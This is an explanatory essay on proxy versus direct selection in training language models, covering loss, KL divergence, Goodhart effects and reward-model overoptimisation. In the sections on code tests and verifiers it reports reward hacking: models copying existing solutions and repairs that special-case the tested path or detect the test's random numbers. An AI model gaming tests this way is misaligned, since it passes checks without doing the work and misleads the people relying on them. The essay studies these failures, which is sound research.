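# Selecting directly for a target and training on a proxy: how learned systems acquire the properties their makers want

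## The distinction and the terms it needs

Machine learning is the practice of building a computer system by adjusting it on data instead of writing its rules by hand. The people who build such a system want it to have certain properties, such as translating accurately or writing code that works. They can pursue a property in two ways. In direct selection, they score the system's output on a test of the property itself, then keep or reinforce whatever scores well. In training on a proxy, they optimise some other quantity that tends to accompany the property, and the system acquires the property as a result. Developers of language models do both, usually starting with a long period of training on a proxy, text prediction.

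### Language models and predictive loss

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for each token that could come next. Tokens are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. To write, the program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole text is the probability of the first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on to the end (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers, commonly billions of them.

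Next-token prediction is also how the model learns. The training program takes text that people have already written and checks, at each position, how much probability the model gave to the token that really follows. Suppose a line of code begins "for i in range(" and the next token in the file is "n". If the model gave "n" a probability of 0.25, its loss on that token is −ln 0.25, or 1.39 nats. (A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms; the same loss is 2 bits.) At a probability of 0.9 the loss would be 0.11 nats, at 0.01 it would be 4.61. The predictive loss, also called cross-entropy, is the average over all T tokens of the text:

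predictive loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token t | all tokens before t)

Three tokens with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.9 give an average loss of 0.73 nats. The formula does not measure whether the text is true or useful. If a file in the training data has a bug, a model lowers its loss on that file by predicting the bug.

Developers reduce the loss with gradient descent. The training program uses calculus to find, for each parameter, the direction in which a small change would reduce the loss on the current batch of text. It moves each parameter slightly in that direction, then repeats this with the next batch.

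### Pretraining, post-training and KL divergence

Pretraining is next-token prediction on a very large and mixed body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the process in unusual detail for a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Their pretraining mix holds 5.9 trillion tokens: 76% from web pages, 14% from academic documents, about 7% from code on GitHub and the rest from mathematical text and encyclopedias. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text without any particular tendency to answer questions. For example, Lambert prompts the base version of Llama 3.1 405B with the opening words of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, a treaty on plant varieties and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, replies to the same words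 with two sentences that name Bush and give the dates of his terms.

Post-training covers everything that developers do to the model after that point, and Lambert sorts it into three kinds. In supervised fine-tuning, next-token training continues on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with answers worth copying. Preference tuning uses judgements that one answer is better than another. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model produces its own answers, a program checks them, and training raises the probability of answers that pass. (Reinforcement learning in general means learning from a score on one's own attempts; the score may also come from people or another model.) The order of the stages varies between developers. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the stages behind several open models: Apertus 1.5 8B had reinforcement learning before preference tuning, OLMo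 2 7B had it after, and one line of Olmo 3 went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without demonstrations. Post-training is also much shorter than pretraining. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, pretraining and its follow-up stages took about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 processors, and post-training took about nine.

To say how far post-training has moved a model, researchers use the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence between two probability distributions P and Q:

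KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

Suppose a base model produces working code on a task half the time, so its distribution Q over the two outcomes, works and fails, is (0.5, 0.5). After training it succeeds nine times in ten, so P is (0.9, 0.1). The divergence KL(P‖Q) is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37 nats. The divergence over complete programs would be at least as large. The order of the two distributions matters, since KL(Q‖P) is about 0.51 nats.

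Predictive loss has a minimum set by variation in the corpus, and KL divergence measures how far a model's loss is above it. If one token follows a given line of code 90% of the time in the corpus and another follows it 10% of the time, even a perfect model has an average loss of 0.325 nats there. A model that gives each token a 50% probability has a loss of 0.693 nats. The difference, 0.368 nats, is the KL divergence of the model from the corpus. Minimising predictive loss therefore means bringing the model's distribution as close as possible to that of the text, whatever the text is like.

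### Target, measure, proxy and training signal

Correct code is a convenient running case, because in it the things that people tend to run together come apart.

The target is the property the makers want, which in this example is code that does what the user needs. Nobody can compute that directly, so developers adopt a measure, usually a set of unit tests, which are small programs that run the code on particular inputs and check the results. A proxy is a quantity that correlates with the target and that developers optimise in its place. In pretraining, the proxy is the predictive loss on a corpus containing a lot of code, most of which more or less works. The training signal is the number used to update the model, which is the proxy during pretraining and the measure when developers reinforce programs that pass the tests.

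A measure can fall short of the target in two ways, as when tests pass a wrong program (a false positive) or fail a correct one (a false negative). Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, estimated the false positives on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which a model must repair real faults in open-source software. He asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to write repairs that would pass the tests without fixing the fault, then ran each passing repair beside the reference fix. On 11 of the 49 tasks, the tests passed a repair that behaved differently from the reference. When a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, wrote the repairs, this happened on 28 or 29 tasks. A repair that behaves differently is not always wrong, and the difference appeared on an input described in the fault report for only four of the 11 tasks. False negatives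 can be as common. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard tasks from the same benchmark, which found that the tests for at least 59% of them rejected correct solutions.

### Four routes by which a property enters a model

A model can acquire a property, such as writing correct code, as a by-product of training on the proxy, through filtering, through reward, or by imitating examples that have the property. The Olmo 3 pipeline uses all four for code.

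Pretraining is the by-product route. At every position in the corpus, the training program compares the model's predicted probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts all the parameters. No one checks whether the model can program. It learns to program to the extent that predicting 409 billion tokens of GitHub code requires something like knowing how code works.

Filtering compares finished products by score and changes only which ones are kept. The simplest filter, best-of-N, draws N answers and shows the user the one with the highest score. Ettinger and colleagues had another model, QwQ-32B, write up to 16 answers to each of a large set of programming problems, then kept the answers that passed tests written by GPT-4.1. Filtering doesn't change any of the model's parameters, so developers who want to change the model itself have to follow it with another step.

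The Olmo 3 developers then used the surviving programs as demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model by imitation. As in pretraining, the training program compares predicted probabilities with a given next token and adjusts all the parameters by the same formula, but here somebody chose the text because it has the desired property. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, write this step as minimising the KL divergence of the model from the demonstrations. The model is compared with one particular answer, token by token, so the loss rises wherever it prefers another wording or variable name, even if the resulting program would run equally well.

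Training with a reward doesn't require a given answer. The model attempts a problem several times, a rule scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make better-scoring attempts more probable. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) explains this loop step by step. In the version used for Olmo 3, each attempt's score is compared with the average for its group. If two programs out of eight pass all their tests and passing earns a reward of 1, the group average is 0.25, so each passing program gets +0.75 and each failing program gets −0.25. The update raises or lowers the probability of each program's tokens in proportion to these values. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every value is zero and the group provides no direction for an update. Ettinger and colleagues discard these groups. They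 also tried using the percentage of tests passed as the score, which can separate attempts that would all score zero under the pass-or-fail reward.

Many reward schemes include a term that holds the model near its starting point:

objective = average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

A large β allows little movement. Clay and colleagues give the usual reasons for including the term, which are that it guards against exploiting flaws in the reward and against loss of fluency. Ettinger and colleagues left it out and report that this neither destabilised training nor led to overoptimisation, where further optimising a proxy stops helping the target or harms it.

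The route is the kind of signal that reaches the model. Li and Liu argue that the choice between imitation and reward does not determine whether training refines existing abilities or produces new ones. Demonstrations from a stronger model may contain solutions that the model in training would never have written, while a reward with a large β may only make an occasional success frequent. The route is therefore separate from reachability, which is how readily a given model can reach a behaviour.

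### How far the word "selection" fits

Selection in the strict sense requires several candidates, a way to score them, and the survival of only some. Filtering fits this definition exactly. Gradient descent on predictive loss does not, because it has only one set of parameters, which it changes slightly at each step. One can describe each step as choosing the best of the immediate neighbours of the current parameters, although nobody builds or runs those neighbours as models. The common comparison of training with evolution or breeding is still useful, but it is least accurate on this point.

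Reinforcement learning sits between the two. It selects among actual variants, but these are a model's answers rather than separate models. When a program fails its tests, training changes the parameters to make that program less likely, rather than just discarding it. Because every answer comes from the same parameters, reinforcing one program also shifts the model's behaviour on prompts that nobody scored. "Direct selection" is still a reasonable term here, because a score on finished outputs determines which behaviour becomes more common, but it would be a stretch for training on predictive loss.

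One practical obstacle to running gradient descent directly on the target is that it needs a quantity that changes smoothly as the parameters change. Predictive loss does, but a program's test result is either pass or fail, and is known only after the program has run. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by sampling answers. As Clay and colleagues note, the reward need not be differentiable, because the training program takes the derivative of the probability of each sampled answer and uses the reward only as a weight.

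The word "selection" can also suggest too much about what goes on inside the model. The essay *Optimisation* distinguishes two explanations for behaviour that reliably achieves some outcome. Predictions about how to achieve the outcome may guide the behaviour, or a process may have selected the behaviour for achieving it. Many cases involve both. When developers reinforce programs for passing tests, the model does not necessarily represent the tests or work toward passing them. It may just acquire better programming habits. A low predictive loss also does not make a model "predictive" in the essay's sense, because forecasting the next token is different from forecasting the effects of one's own actions.

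### Degrees of directness

In most cases, we can tell whether training selects directly for a target by asking whether the training signal would differ between two outputs that differ in the target and in nothing else that the training program records. When the target is correct code and the signal comes from unit tests, the signal differs wherever the tests cover the difference and nowhere else. Predictive loss on a code corpus rarely separates correct code from incorrect code cleanly, because it compares the output with what somebody wrote. Directness is therefore a matter of degree, and it always relates a signal to a stated target.

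Human ratings are the standard example. Developers show people two answers and reinforce the kind that people prefer. This selects directly for approval, but if the target is helpfulness, it trains on a proxy, since people can approve of an answer that does not help them. Lambert calls the reward signal in such training "at best a proxy objective". The best-known gap between the proxy and the target is length. Lambert prints replies to the same question from two versions of Tülu 3 70B, one from before preference tuning and one from after. The information is similar, but the later reply is longer and has numbered points, bold type and headings. Longer answers won so often on automatic leaderboards that two of them, AlpacaEval and WildBench, added corrections for length.

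People rarely rate each answer during training. Instead, the answers are scored by a reward model (a second model that predicts human ratings) or by a general language model acting as judge. Either substitute adds a step between the signal and the target. For open-ended chat, Ettinger and colleagues had Qwen3 32B score each answer between 0 and 1.

| Signal | What a good value establishes | What developers want it to stand for |
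|---|---|---|
| Predictive loss on a code corpus | The model gives high probability to code that people wrote | Ability to write correct code |
| Unit tests | The program behaves as expected on the tested inputs | Correct code |
| Human preference | A rater liked this answer better | Helpfulness |
| Reward model score | The answer resembles answers that raters liked | Human preference, and helpfulness behind it |
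| Score from a judge model | Another model rates the answer highly | Quality as a careful person would see it |

Preference tuning for the reasoning version of Olmo 3 used model size as a proxy for answer quality. For each prompt, Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred answer from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen 3 0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller. No person or program checked that the preferred answer was better. Training on the contrast between the two answers improved Olmo 3, whereas fine-tuning on the large model's answers alone had made it worse.

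The same signal can be direct for one target and indirect for another. The Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, examined how its own coding model behaved while earning test-based rewards. Attempts passed 60% of the time overall. In about 4% of attempts the model went looking for an existing copy of the solution, and those attempts passed 72% of the time. If all that anyone wants is a correct repair, a copied repair is fine. If the makers want a model that can repair software whose solution is not lying about, these are false positives, and reinforcing them trains the wrong thing. (The association is weak, and the measurements are a developer's own.)

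The Qwen Team holds that every verifier is only a proxy for what people intend. Taken literally, this means that no selection is direct, but the team's analysis allows for degrees. It rates a signal on faithfulness (how much of the intent it reflects), robustness (whether it stays faithful as a model learns to satisfy it) and scalability (whether it is practical enough to use in training). Unit tests do well on scalability and fairly well on robustness, but reflect little of the intent. Judge models reflect more of it but are easier to fool. Expert review is faithful and robust, but far too slow. Directness, as used here, is close to faithfulness, so a direct signal is not necessarily robust.

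Rajan gives an example of what a fairly direct signal can miss. He examined the training data of SWE-agent-LM-32B, a coding model trained to imitate recorded repair sessions, which its makers had kept only if the final code passed its tests. Among 873 repairs worded differently from the reference fix, 169 gave a different result from it on a case described in the fault report. A reviewing model judged 60 of these, or 6.9% of the 873, to be plainly wrong. One repair made an exception for the exact path that the test checks. Another checked for the test's random numbers and returned answers from a table. All the reviewers were language models, with no human labels. The share judged wrong ranges from 6.4% to 10.5% depending on the reviewer, so the large majority of these repairs, all of which passed the tests, were not judged wrong.

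### Two hard cases

The first test of the definition is a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's parameters, chosen by benchmark score. Ettinger and colleagues ran the same supervised fine-tuning of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 at four learning rates, which set the size of each parameter step. They picked the best candidates on a suite of benchmarks, put informal "vibe-test" questions to them, and finally averaged the parameters of two. Each checkpoint got its abilities by imitation, but the choice between them was direct selection for benchmark performance. It was also selection in the strict sense, because there were real variants and only some survived.

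It was also a small amount of selection. Picking one of four candidates shifts the distribution over outcomes by at most ln 4, or 1.39 nats, from a random pick, whereas more than two million demonstrations shaped the parameters. But a development team makes such choices month after month, and together these choices can fit a model to the team's own tests. For this reason, Ettinger and colleagues set aside four benchmarks and did not run Olmo 3 on them until its release.

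Training on a corpus filtered for quality is harder to classify, because the developers select documents and don't score the model. Olmo 3's filter was a small classifier trained with chat conversations, instructions with answers, and plain-language explanations as positive examples, and 30 gigabytes of ordinary web text as negative examples. "Quality" here means resemblance to the positive examples. The developers selected documents directly for that resemblance, then trained the model on them with a predictive loss. For any property of the model, this is still training on a proxy, though the filtering brings the proxy closer to the target. Stricter filtering would gradually turn the procedure into imitation, with no sharp line between the two, until every remaining document showed the wanted property.

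To decide how much of Olmo 3's training text to take from each source and topic, Ettinger and colleagues trained many models of 30 million parameters, about a thousandth the size of the final one, each on a different mix. They measured how well each model predicted the correct answers to benchmark questions, fitted a regression from mix to result, and chose the mix with the best predicted result. They used predictive loss on the correct answers rather than accuracy because models this small do no better than chance on many benchmarks. Where accuracy is usable, it may be the better guide. *GFlowPO* (2026), a study of automatic prompt search, compared accuracy with the probability of the correct answers on 1,000 prompts across six text-classification tasks. On all six, accuracy on the training examples was more closely correlated with accuracy on new ones, and the study used accuracy as its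 objective. The Olmo 3 data mix was therefore selected directly for a proxy of benchmark accuracy, using much smaller models, while the final model's own parameters came from training it to predict the text.

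## How far a correlated proxy carries the target

### Direct and indirect selection in breeding

Plant and animal breeders compared direct with indirect selection long before anyone trained a language model. They often cannot measure the trait they want, or cannot measure it under the conditions that matter. A breeder may want animals that grow fast on poor feed but have only rich feed at the breeding station. Falconer, in *Selection of mice for growth on high and low planes of nutrition*, treated growth on each kind of feed as a separate trait, with a genetic correlation between the two. The problem is then to predict how much selecting for one trait improves the other.

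An animal's measured value for a trait combines its breeding value, which is the inherited part it can pass on, with a remainder that comes from upbringing, luck and measurement error. Heritability, h², is the share of the variation in measured values that comes from variation in breeding values. Its square root, h, is the correlation between measured values and breeding values, so it shows how well the measurement predicts what the breeder wants to improve. Selection intensity, i, is the difference between the average measured value of the chosen parents and that of the whole population, in standard deviations.

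Suppose the breeder selects on the target itself, x. The chosen parents stand i standard deviations above average in measured value, but only i × h_x standard deviations above average in breeding value. The next generation improves by

direct response = i × h_x × σ_x

where σ_x is the standard deviation of the breeding values for the target. If the breeder selects on a proxy y instead, the parents stand i × h_y standard deviations above average in breeding value for the proxy. The genetic correlation r between the two traits sets how much of this reaches the target:

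correlated response = i × h_y × r × σ_x

At equal selection intensity, the ratio of the correlated to the direct response is r × h_y / h_x. Walsh (2018), in *Lecture 6*, shows that unequal intensities multiply this ratio by i_y / i_x. A breeder who can measure the proxy in both sexes but the target in only one can select more intensely on the proxy.

If the genetic correlation is 0.8 and h is 0.9 for the proxy and 0.4 for the target, selecting on the proxy improves the target 0.8 × 0.9 / 0.4 = 1.8 times as much as selecting on the target directly. At a selection intensity of 1, the gains are 0.72 and 0.40 standard deviations of the target's breeding value. Selecting on a precisely measured proxy can therefore work better than selecting on a noisily measured target, even when the correlation is imperfect. With these values of h, the proxy works better as long as the correlation is above 0.44.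 If h for the target were 0.8, the correlation would have to be above 0.89.

Falconer thought that a correlated response would seldom exceed the direct one, and that only a great increase in heritability could justify selecting animals in an environment other than the one where they will live. His *Selection in different environments* adds that many experiments have supported this general rule. Selecting on a proxy probably works better than selecting directly more often for language model developers than for breeders, because some of the developers' direct measures carry almost no information at the scale where they have to make a choice. On tasks where the small models used to choose the Olmo 3 data mix scored at chance, h was close to zero, and almost any precise proxy with some correlation to the target would have been better.

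Averaging repeated measurements of the target can close such a gap. If the noise is independent across measurements, averaging six of them raises h from 0.4 to 0.73, just above the proxy's 0.72. The proxy in the example is therefore worth using only if six measurements of the target cost more than one of the proxy. Averaging helps breeders less, since measuring the same animal again does not remove the effects of its upbringing.

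Walsh also warns against inferring the genetic correlation between two traits from their measured values. In his example, selection on one trait leaves the chosen parents 5 units above average in a second trait, which has a heritability of 0.3. The offspring's change in the second trait depends on the genetic correlation, so it may be more or less than 0.3 × 5, or 1.5 units, and may even be negative. Two traits can be correlated in a population merely because some animals had a better start in life, which a breeder cannot select for. A developer has the same problem when a proxy and a target are correlated across existing models for reasons that training does not affect.

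### The gain and the cost of best-of-N

Best-of-N sampling follows the same arithmetic. Suppose that, over a model's answers to a prompt, the score and the target quality follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. Measure both in standard deviations from their averages. The highest of N scores is on average m_N, the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. An answer with score s has an expected quality of ρ × s, so

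expected gain in the target = ρ × m_N

The correlation ρ between a score and the target reflects both noise in the measurement and how closely the measured trait tracks the target. It would be 0.4 for the breeder's noisy measurement of the target and 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, for the precise proxy. A perfect measurement of the target has a ρ of 1.

| Candidates N | Gain when selecting on the target itself | Gain with a proxy correlated at 0.5 | KL divergence in nats |
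|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.88 | 1.84 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 5.91 |
| 2,900 | 3.53 | 1.77 | 6.97 |

Choosing the best of 16 candidates on the target itself gains 1.77 standard deviations on average. To get the same gain with a proxy correlated at 0.5, the chosen candidate has to score 3.53 standard deviations above the mean on the proxy, which takes nearly 3,000 candidates. Halving the correlation halves the gain at a fixed N, but making up the loss takes far more than twice as many candidates because the expected maximum grows very slowly with N. Whether the proxy is still worth using depends on its price. Running a reward model on 3,000 answers may well be cheaper than paying an expert to read 16, although generating the answers also costs money.

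The last column gives the distance between the distribution of chosen answers and the model's ordinary distribution. To derive it, let u be the share of the model's answers that score below a given answer. For ordinary answers, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of N it has density N × u^(N−1), since the other N−1 candidates must all score lower. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this density over the winners, which is ln N + (N−1) × (average of ln u). The average of ln u for the largest of N uniform draws is −1/N, and so

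KL(best-of-N ‖ model) = ln N − (N−1)/N

The derivation assumes that no two candidates tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is in general an upper bound on the divergence, for every N and every prompt. The divergence is far below this bound when the model has few distinct answers or when many answers share the top score. Suppose half of a model's programs pass a test, and best-of-16 picks at random among those that pass. It almost always finds a passing program, and each passing program becomes twice as probable. The divergence is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 1.84.

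The gain available for a given divergence has a ceiling. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, consider a normally distributed reward with standard deviation σ and any method of choosing answers that stays within K nats of a starting model blind to the reward. For every positive number t, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2. The choice of t that makes this smallest is √(2K)/σ, which gives

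gain ≤ σ × √(2K)

Best-of-16 has a divergence of 1.84 nats and gains 1.77 standard deviations, close to the ceiling of 1.92 at that divergence. Because the ceiling grows with the square root of the divergence, selecting near it on a proxy with correlation ρ takes about 1/ρ² times as much divergence as selecting directly on the target for the same gain. For a correlation of 0.5, this predicts a factor of four. In the table, the divergence rises from 1.84 to 6.97 nats, a factor of 3.8.

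### Four ways in which optimisation breaks the correlation

All of this assumes that ρ stays the same however hard one selects. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control, and researchers now use "Goodhart's law" for many failures of this kind. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a Goodhart effect as one in which optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They distinguish regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial effects, which often occur together.

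The regressional effect comes from noise in the score. A candidate with a very high score probably has high quality, but noise has probably raised its score too. Suppose quality and noise are independent and normal, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the score is their sum. A candidate's expected quality is then its score times Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)), which is half its score in this case. The highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates has an average score of 4.58 and an average quality of 2.29, while selecting directly on quality would give an average of 3.24. With 60,000 candidates, the winner's average quality rises to about 3.02. The winner's score is on average twice its quality however many candidates there are, but adding candidates always raises the winner's expected quality. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact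 measure. It is also the mildest effect, and anyone who knows the two variances can correct for it.

An extremal effect occurs when selection moves the candidates into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. Suppose that the quality of an answer is w − w²/10, where w is its length in hundreds of words. Quality rises up to 500 words and then falls. Someone who rates answers of 100, 200 and 300 words finds qualities of 0.9, 1.6 and 2.1. A straight line fits these almost perfectly, with a correlation above 0.99, and predicts a quality of 6.3 at 1,000 words, where the actual quality is zero. None of the rated answers was long enough to show the decline, and beyond 500 words, selecting harder on predicted quality makes the result worse. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the regressional effect to interpolation and the extremal effect to extrapolation, and says the extremal effect is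 harder to anticipate because behaviour may change sharply as a system optimises harder. In this example the fitted line was too simple, but the relationship itself can also change, as when the wind speed exceeds what an instrument can register.

Selecting on a proxy that is correlated with the target can work even when changing the proxy would not affect the target. Well-commented code may be correct more often than uncommented code, because careful programmers tend to write comments and also get the code right. Picking the best-commented of several existing programs then tends to find a correct one, but training a model to add comments need not make its programs any better. Best-of-N is less exposed to this problem than reinforcement learning because it only picks among answers the unmodified model already writes, while updating the parameters can make the model add comments without making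 its code more correct.

In the adversarial cases, another agent pursuing its own goals causes the correlation to collapse. Manheim and Garrabrant's best-known example is a possibly untrue story about colonial India, in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people began to breed cobras for the reward, a source of dead cobras that the authorities had not considered.

### Heavy-tailed error

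Even random noise can ruin a proxy if its distribution has a thick enough tail. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models the score as the goal plus a discrepancy. A normally distributed discrepancy does little harm, but when the discrepancy follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the score and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores.

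In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask whether a KL penalty, which holds the model near its starting point, protects against this. They write the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. They prove that when the reward of the starting model's answers is heavy-tailed, another model can have an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence from the starting model is arbitrarily close to zero.

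The construction makes extreme rewards slightly more common. Suppose the starting model's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t², for t of 1 or more. A new model that gives a reward above 1,000 with probability 0.005, and otherwise behaves as before, has an average reward about 10 higher. Its KL divergence from the starting model is only 0.04 nats. If the new model instead gives a reward above 1,000,000 with probability 0.000005, the average rises by the same 10, with a KL divergence of about 0.00007 nats. For a normally distributed reward with a standard deviation of 1, a rise of 10 would require a KL divergence of at least 50 nats.

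If the true utility V is light-tailed and the error X is heavy-tailed, such a model gets an enormous reward while its average utility is no better than at the start, because it behaves as before nearly all the time. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. But they also prove that weakening the penalty raises average utility without limit if V and X are independent and both light-tailed, V has no upper limit, and the reward's distribution is continuous. A second pair of theorems shows a similar division when the penalty is replaced with a simple threshold on the reward, so the weakness is not specific to KL divergence.

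To see which case applies, they examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On ordinary text from Llama 7B-chat, the larger model's rewards were roughly normally distributed. On random tokens, the smaller model's rewards also looked normally distributed, while the larger model's results were ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences with extreme rewards. Using the best one they found in 1% of answers would have been a very poor trade-off, requiring more than 13 nats to raise average reward by less than 0.03.

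These tests are somewhat reassuring about reward models of that generation, but they covered only two models and measured the reward rather than its error. The positive theorem also requires the error to be independent of utility, which Kwa and colleagues think is false in practice. The negative theorem shows that bad solutions exist, but training may well find other solutions. A bounded reward, such as a pass-or-fail test, rules out this particular failure because no single answer can get an enormous reward. However, a wrong program that passes the test still gets the maximum reward.

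### The overoptimisation curves of 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of how far one can usefully optimise against a reward model. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the numbers needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and defined its score, the gold score, as the truth. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers, set aside a tenth of the comparisons for validation, and trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict the results. Then they optimised language models from the GPT-3 series against the proxies, by best-of-N or by reinforcement learning, and measured how the gold score changed.

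In both cases the gold score rose, reached a peak and fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, these curves fitted the gold score:

best-of-N: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × ln d)

The coefficient α sets the initial rate of improvement, and β sets the rate at which the improvement wears off. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the best-of-N curve would peak at a gain of 1.25 after 6.25 nats and return to zero at 25 nats. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, about 6 nats, then tested its advance prediction in an experiment that went up to N = 60,000, about 10 nats. They chose their formulas because they fitted the data and did not derive them from a theory.

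Larger proxies and more comparisons both gave higher gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. The size of the language model mattered less than one might expect. A 6-billion-parameter model started with a higher gold score and gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at almost the same divergence.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N to achieve the same effect. The two methods looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy score. KL divergence is therefore a poor measure for comparing different methods, although it works well within each. Adding an explicit KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier. The penalty did not improve the best gold score achievable at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may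 depend on the training settings. The result is consistent with the Olmo 3 developers' later experience of training without the penalty.

Gao and colleagues connect the two coefficients to the kinds of Goodhart effect. Regressional error reduces α, since part of every rise in the proxy score is noise. They attribute β, and therefore the fall after the peak, mostly to extremal error, because normal noise alone could never make the gold score fall as the proxy score rises. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it separately. They did not expect their models to be capable enough for adversarial strategies, so they advise caution in extrapolating. The experiment also excluded any gap between what people approve of and what they actually want, because it defined the gold score as the truth.

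### What later work confirms and revises

Direct preference optimisation trains a language model without a separate reward model, using pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds the same rise and fall with such methods. When fitted to win rates judged by GPT-4 instead of gold scores, Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. The shape of the curve is well established, but the logarithm in the formula is not, because a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence fit about as well.

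Aouad and colleagues revise the part that Gao and colleagues had left least clear, the effect of the amount of preference data. In their model, each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed reward, and the developers see M comparisons between pairs of answers before choosing. Comparisons carry information only about the answers that appear in them, of which there are at most 2M. However one uses the data, the gain cannot exceed roughly

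σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(pM)))

where p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first term in the minimum is the ceiling from the KL divergence, and the second is a ceiling from the data. They also prove that, with suitably chosen comparisons, some method comes within a constant factor of this bound.

A sensible divergence budget is therefore about ln(pM) nats. Doubling the number of comparisons, M, raises it by ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies √(ln M) by only 1.4. Because the bound is an upper limit, it can explain why the gain levels off. The fall after the peak needs another explanation, such as extremal error in the proxy.

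The accompanying experiment repeated the 2022 design with newer and larger models. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the gold scores, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. Aouad and colleagues had 8,192 answers to choose from for each of 128 test prompts, and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-N reached with each amount of training data. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A plain logarithm did about as well for this proxy, at 99.0%, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. For the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, the tests favoured √(ln M). The results therefore support steeply diminishing returns from more comparisons much better than they support the exact formula. All the preferences again came from a model, and the stand-in for reinforcement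 learning reweighted existing answers without training anything.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used direct preference optimisation to train models of up to 7 billion parameters on fresh answers labelled by judges of very different strength. Under the weakest judge, a small classifier called DeBERTa, trained models often beat their starting points on harmlessness in more than 90% of comparisons, but their average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks could fall by more than 10 points. Stronger judges gave milder trade-offs and much lower win rates, around 50–60% in one case, so a very high win rate can be a sign of a weak judge. Benchmark accuracy was not the target, so the drops are a sign that the models had deteriorated but do not measure harmlessness. The drops also varied a great deal between runs. For Gemma-2B under DeBERTa, with randomly chosen pairs, the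 average change was −12 points with a standard deviation of 14.

Most proposed remedies limit how strongly the model is optimised against the proxy, or try to keep the proxy accurate for the outputs the model is moving towards. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists limits on how far the model can move from a trusted one, reshaped rewards that flatten out at high values, early stopping, and weaker selection among candidate answers. It argues for combining them, because weaker optimisation doesn't fix an unreliable reward, and reshaping the reward isn't enough if optimisation is unlimited. Aouad and colleagues cite two older ideas as helpful: ensembles of reward models, and pessimistic scoring, which lowers an answer's score when that score is uncertain.

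Developers can address the extremal effect more directly by repeatedly collecting new comparisons on the current model's answers and retraining the reward model, which brings answers that were outside its training range inside it. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds would add β × d × ln k to the final gold score. They did not test this prediction, which assumes that the coefficients stay constant and that the distances add up. The extra rounds would not recover anything lost to regressional noise. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes a continuous version, in which the reward model adapts during training to the language model's internal states. Its motivating example is a reward model that had learned to give high scores to apologies. Answers that exploited a reward model in this way produced different internal states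 in the language model than normal answers did, so using those states may help the reward model detect a problem it would miss from the text alone.

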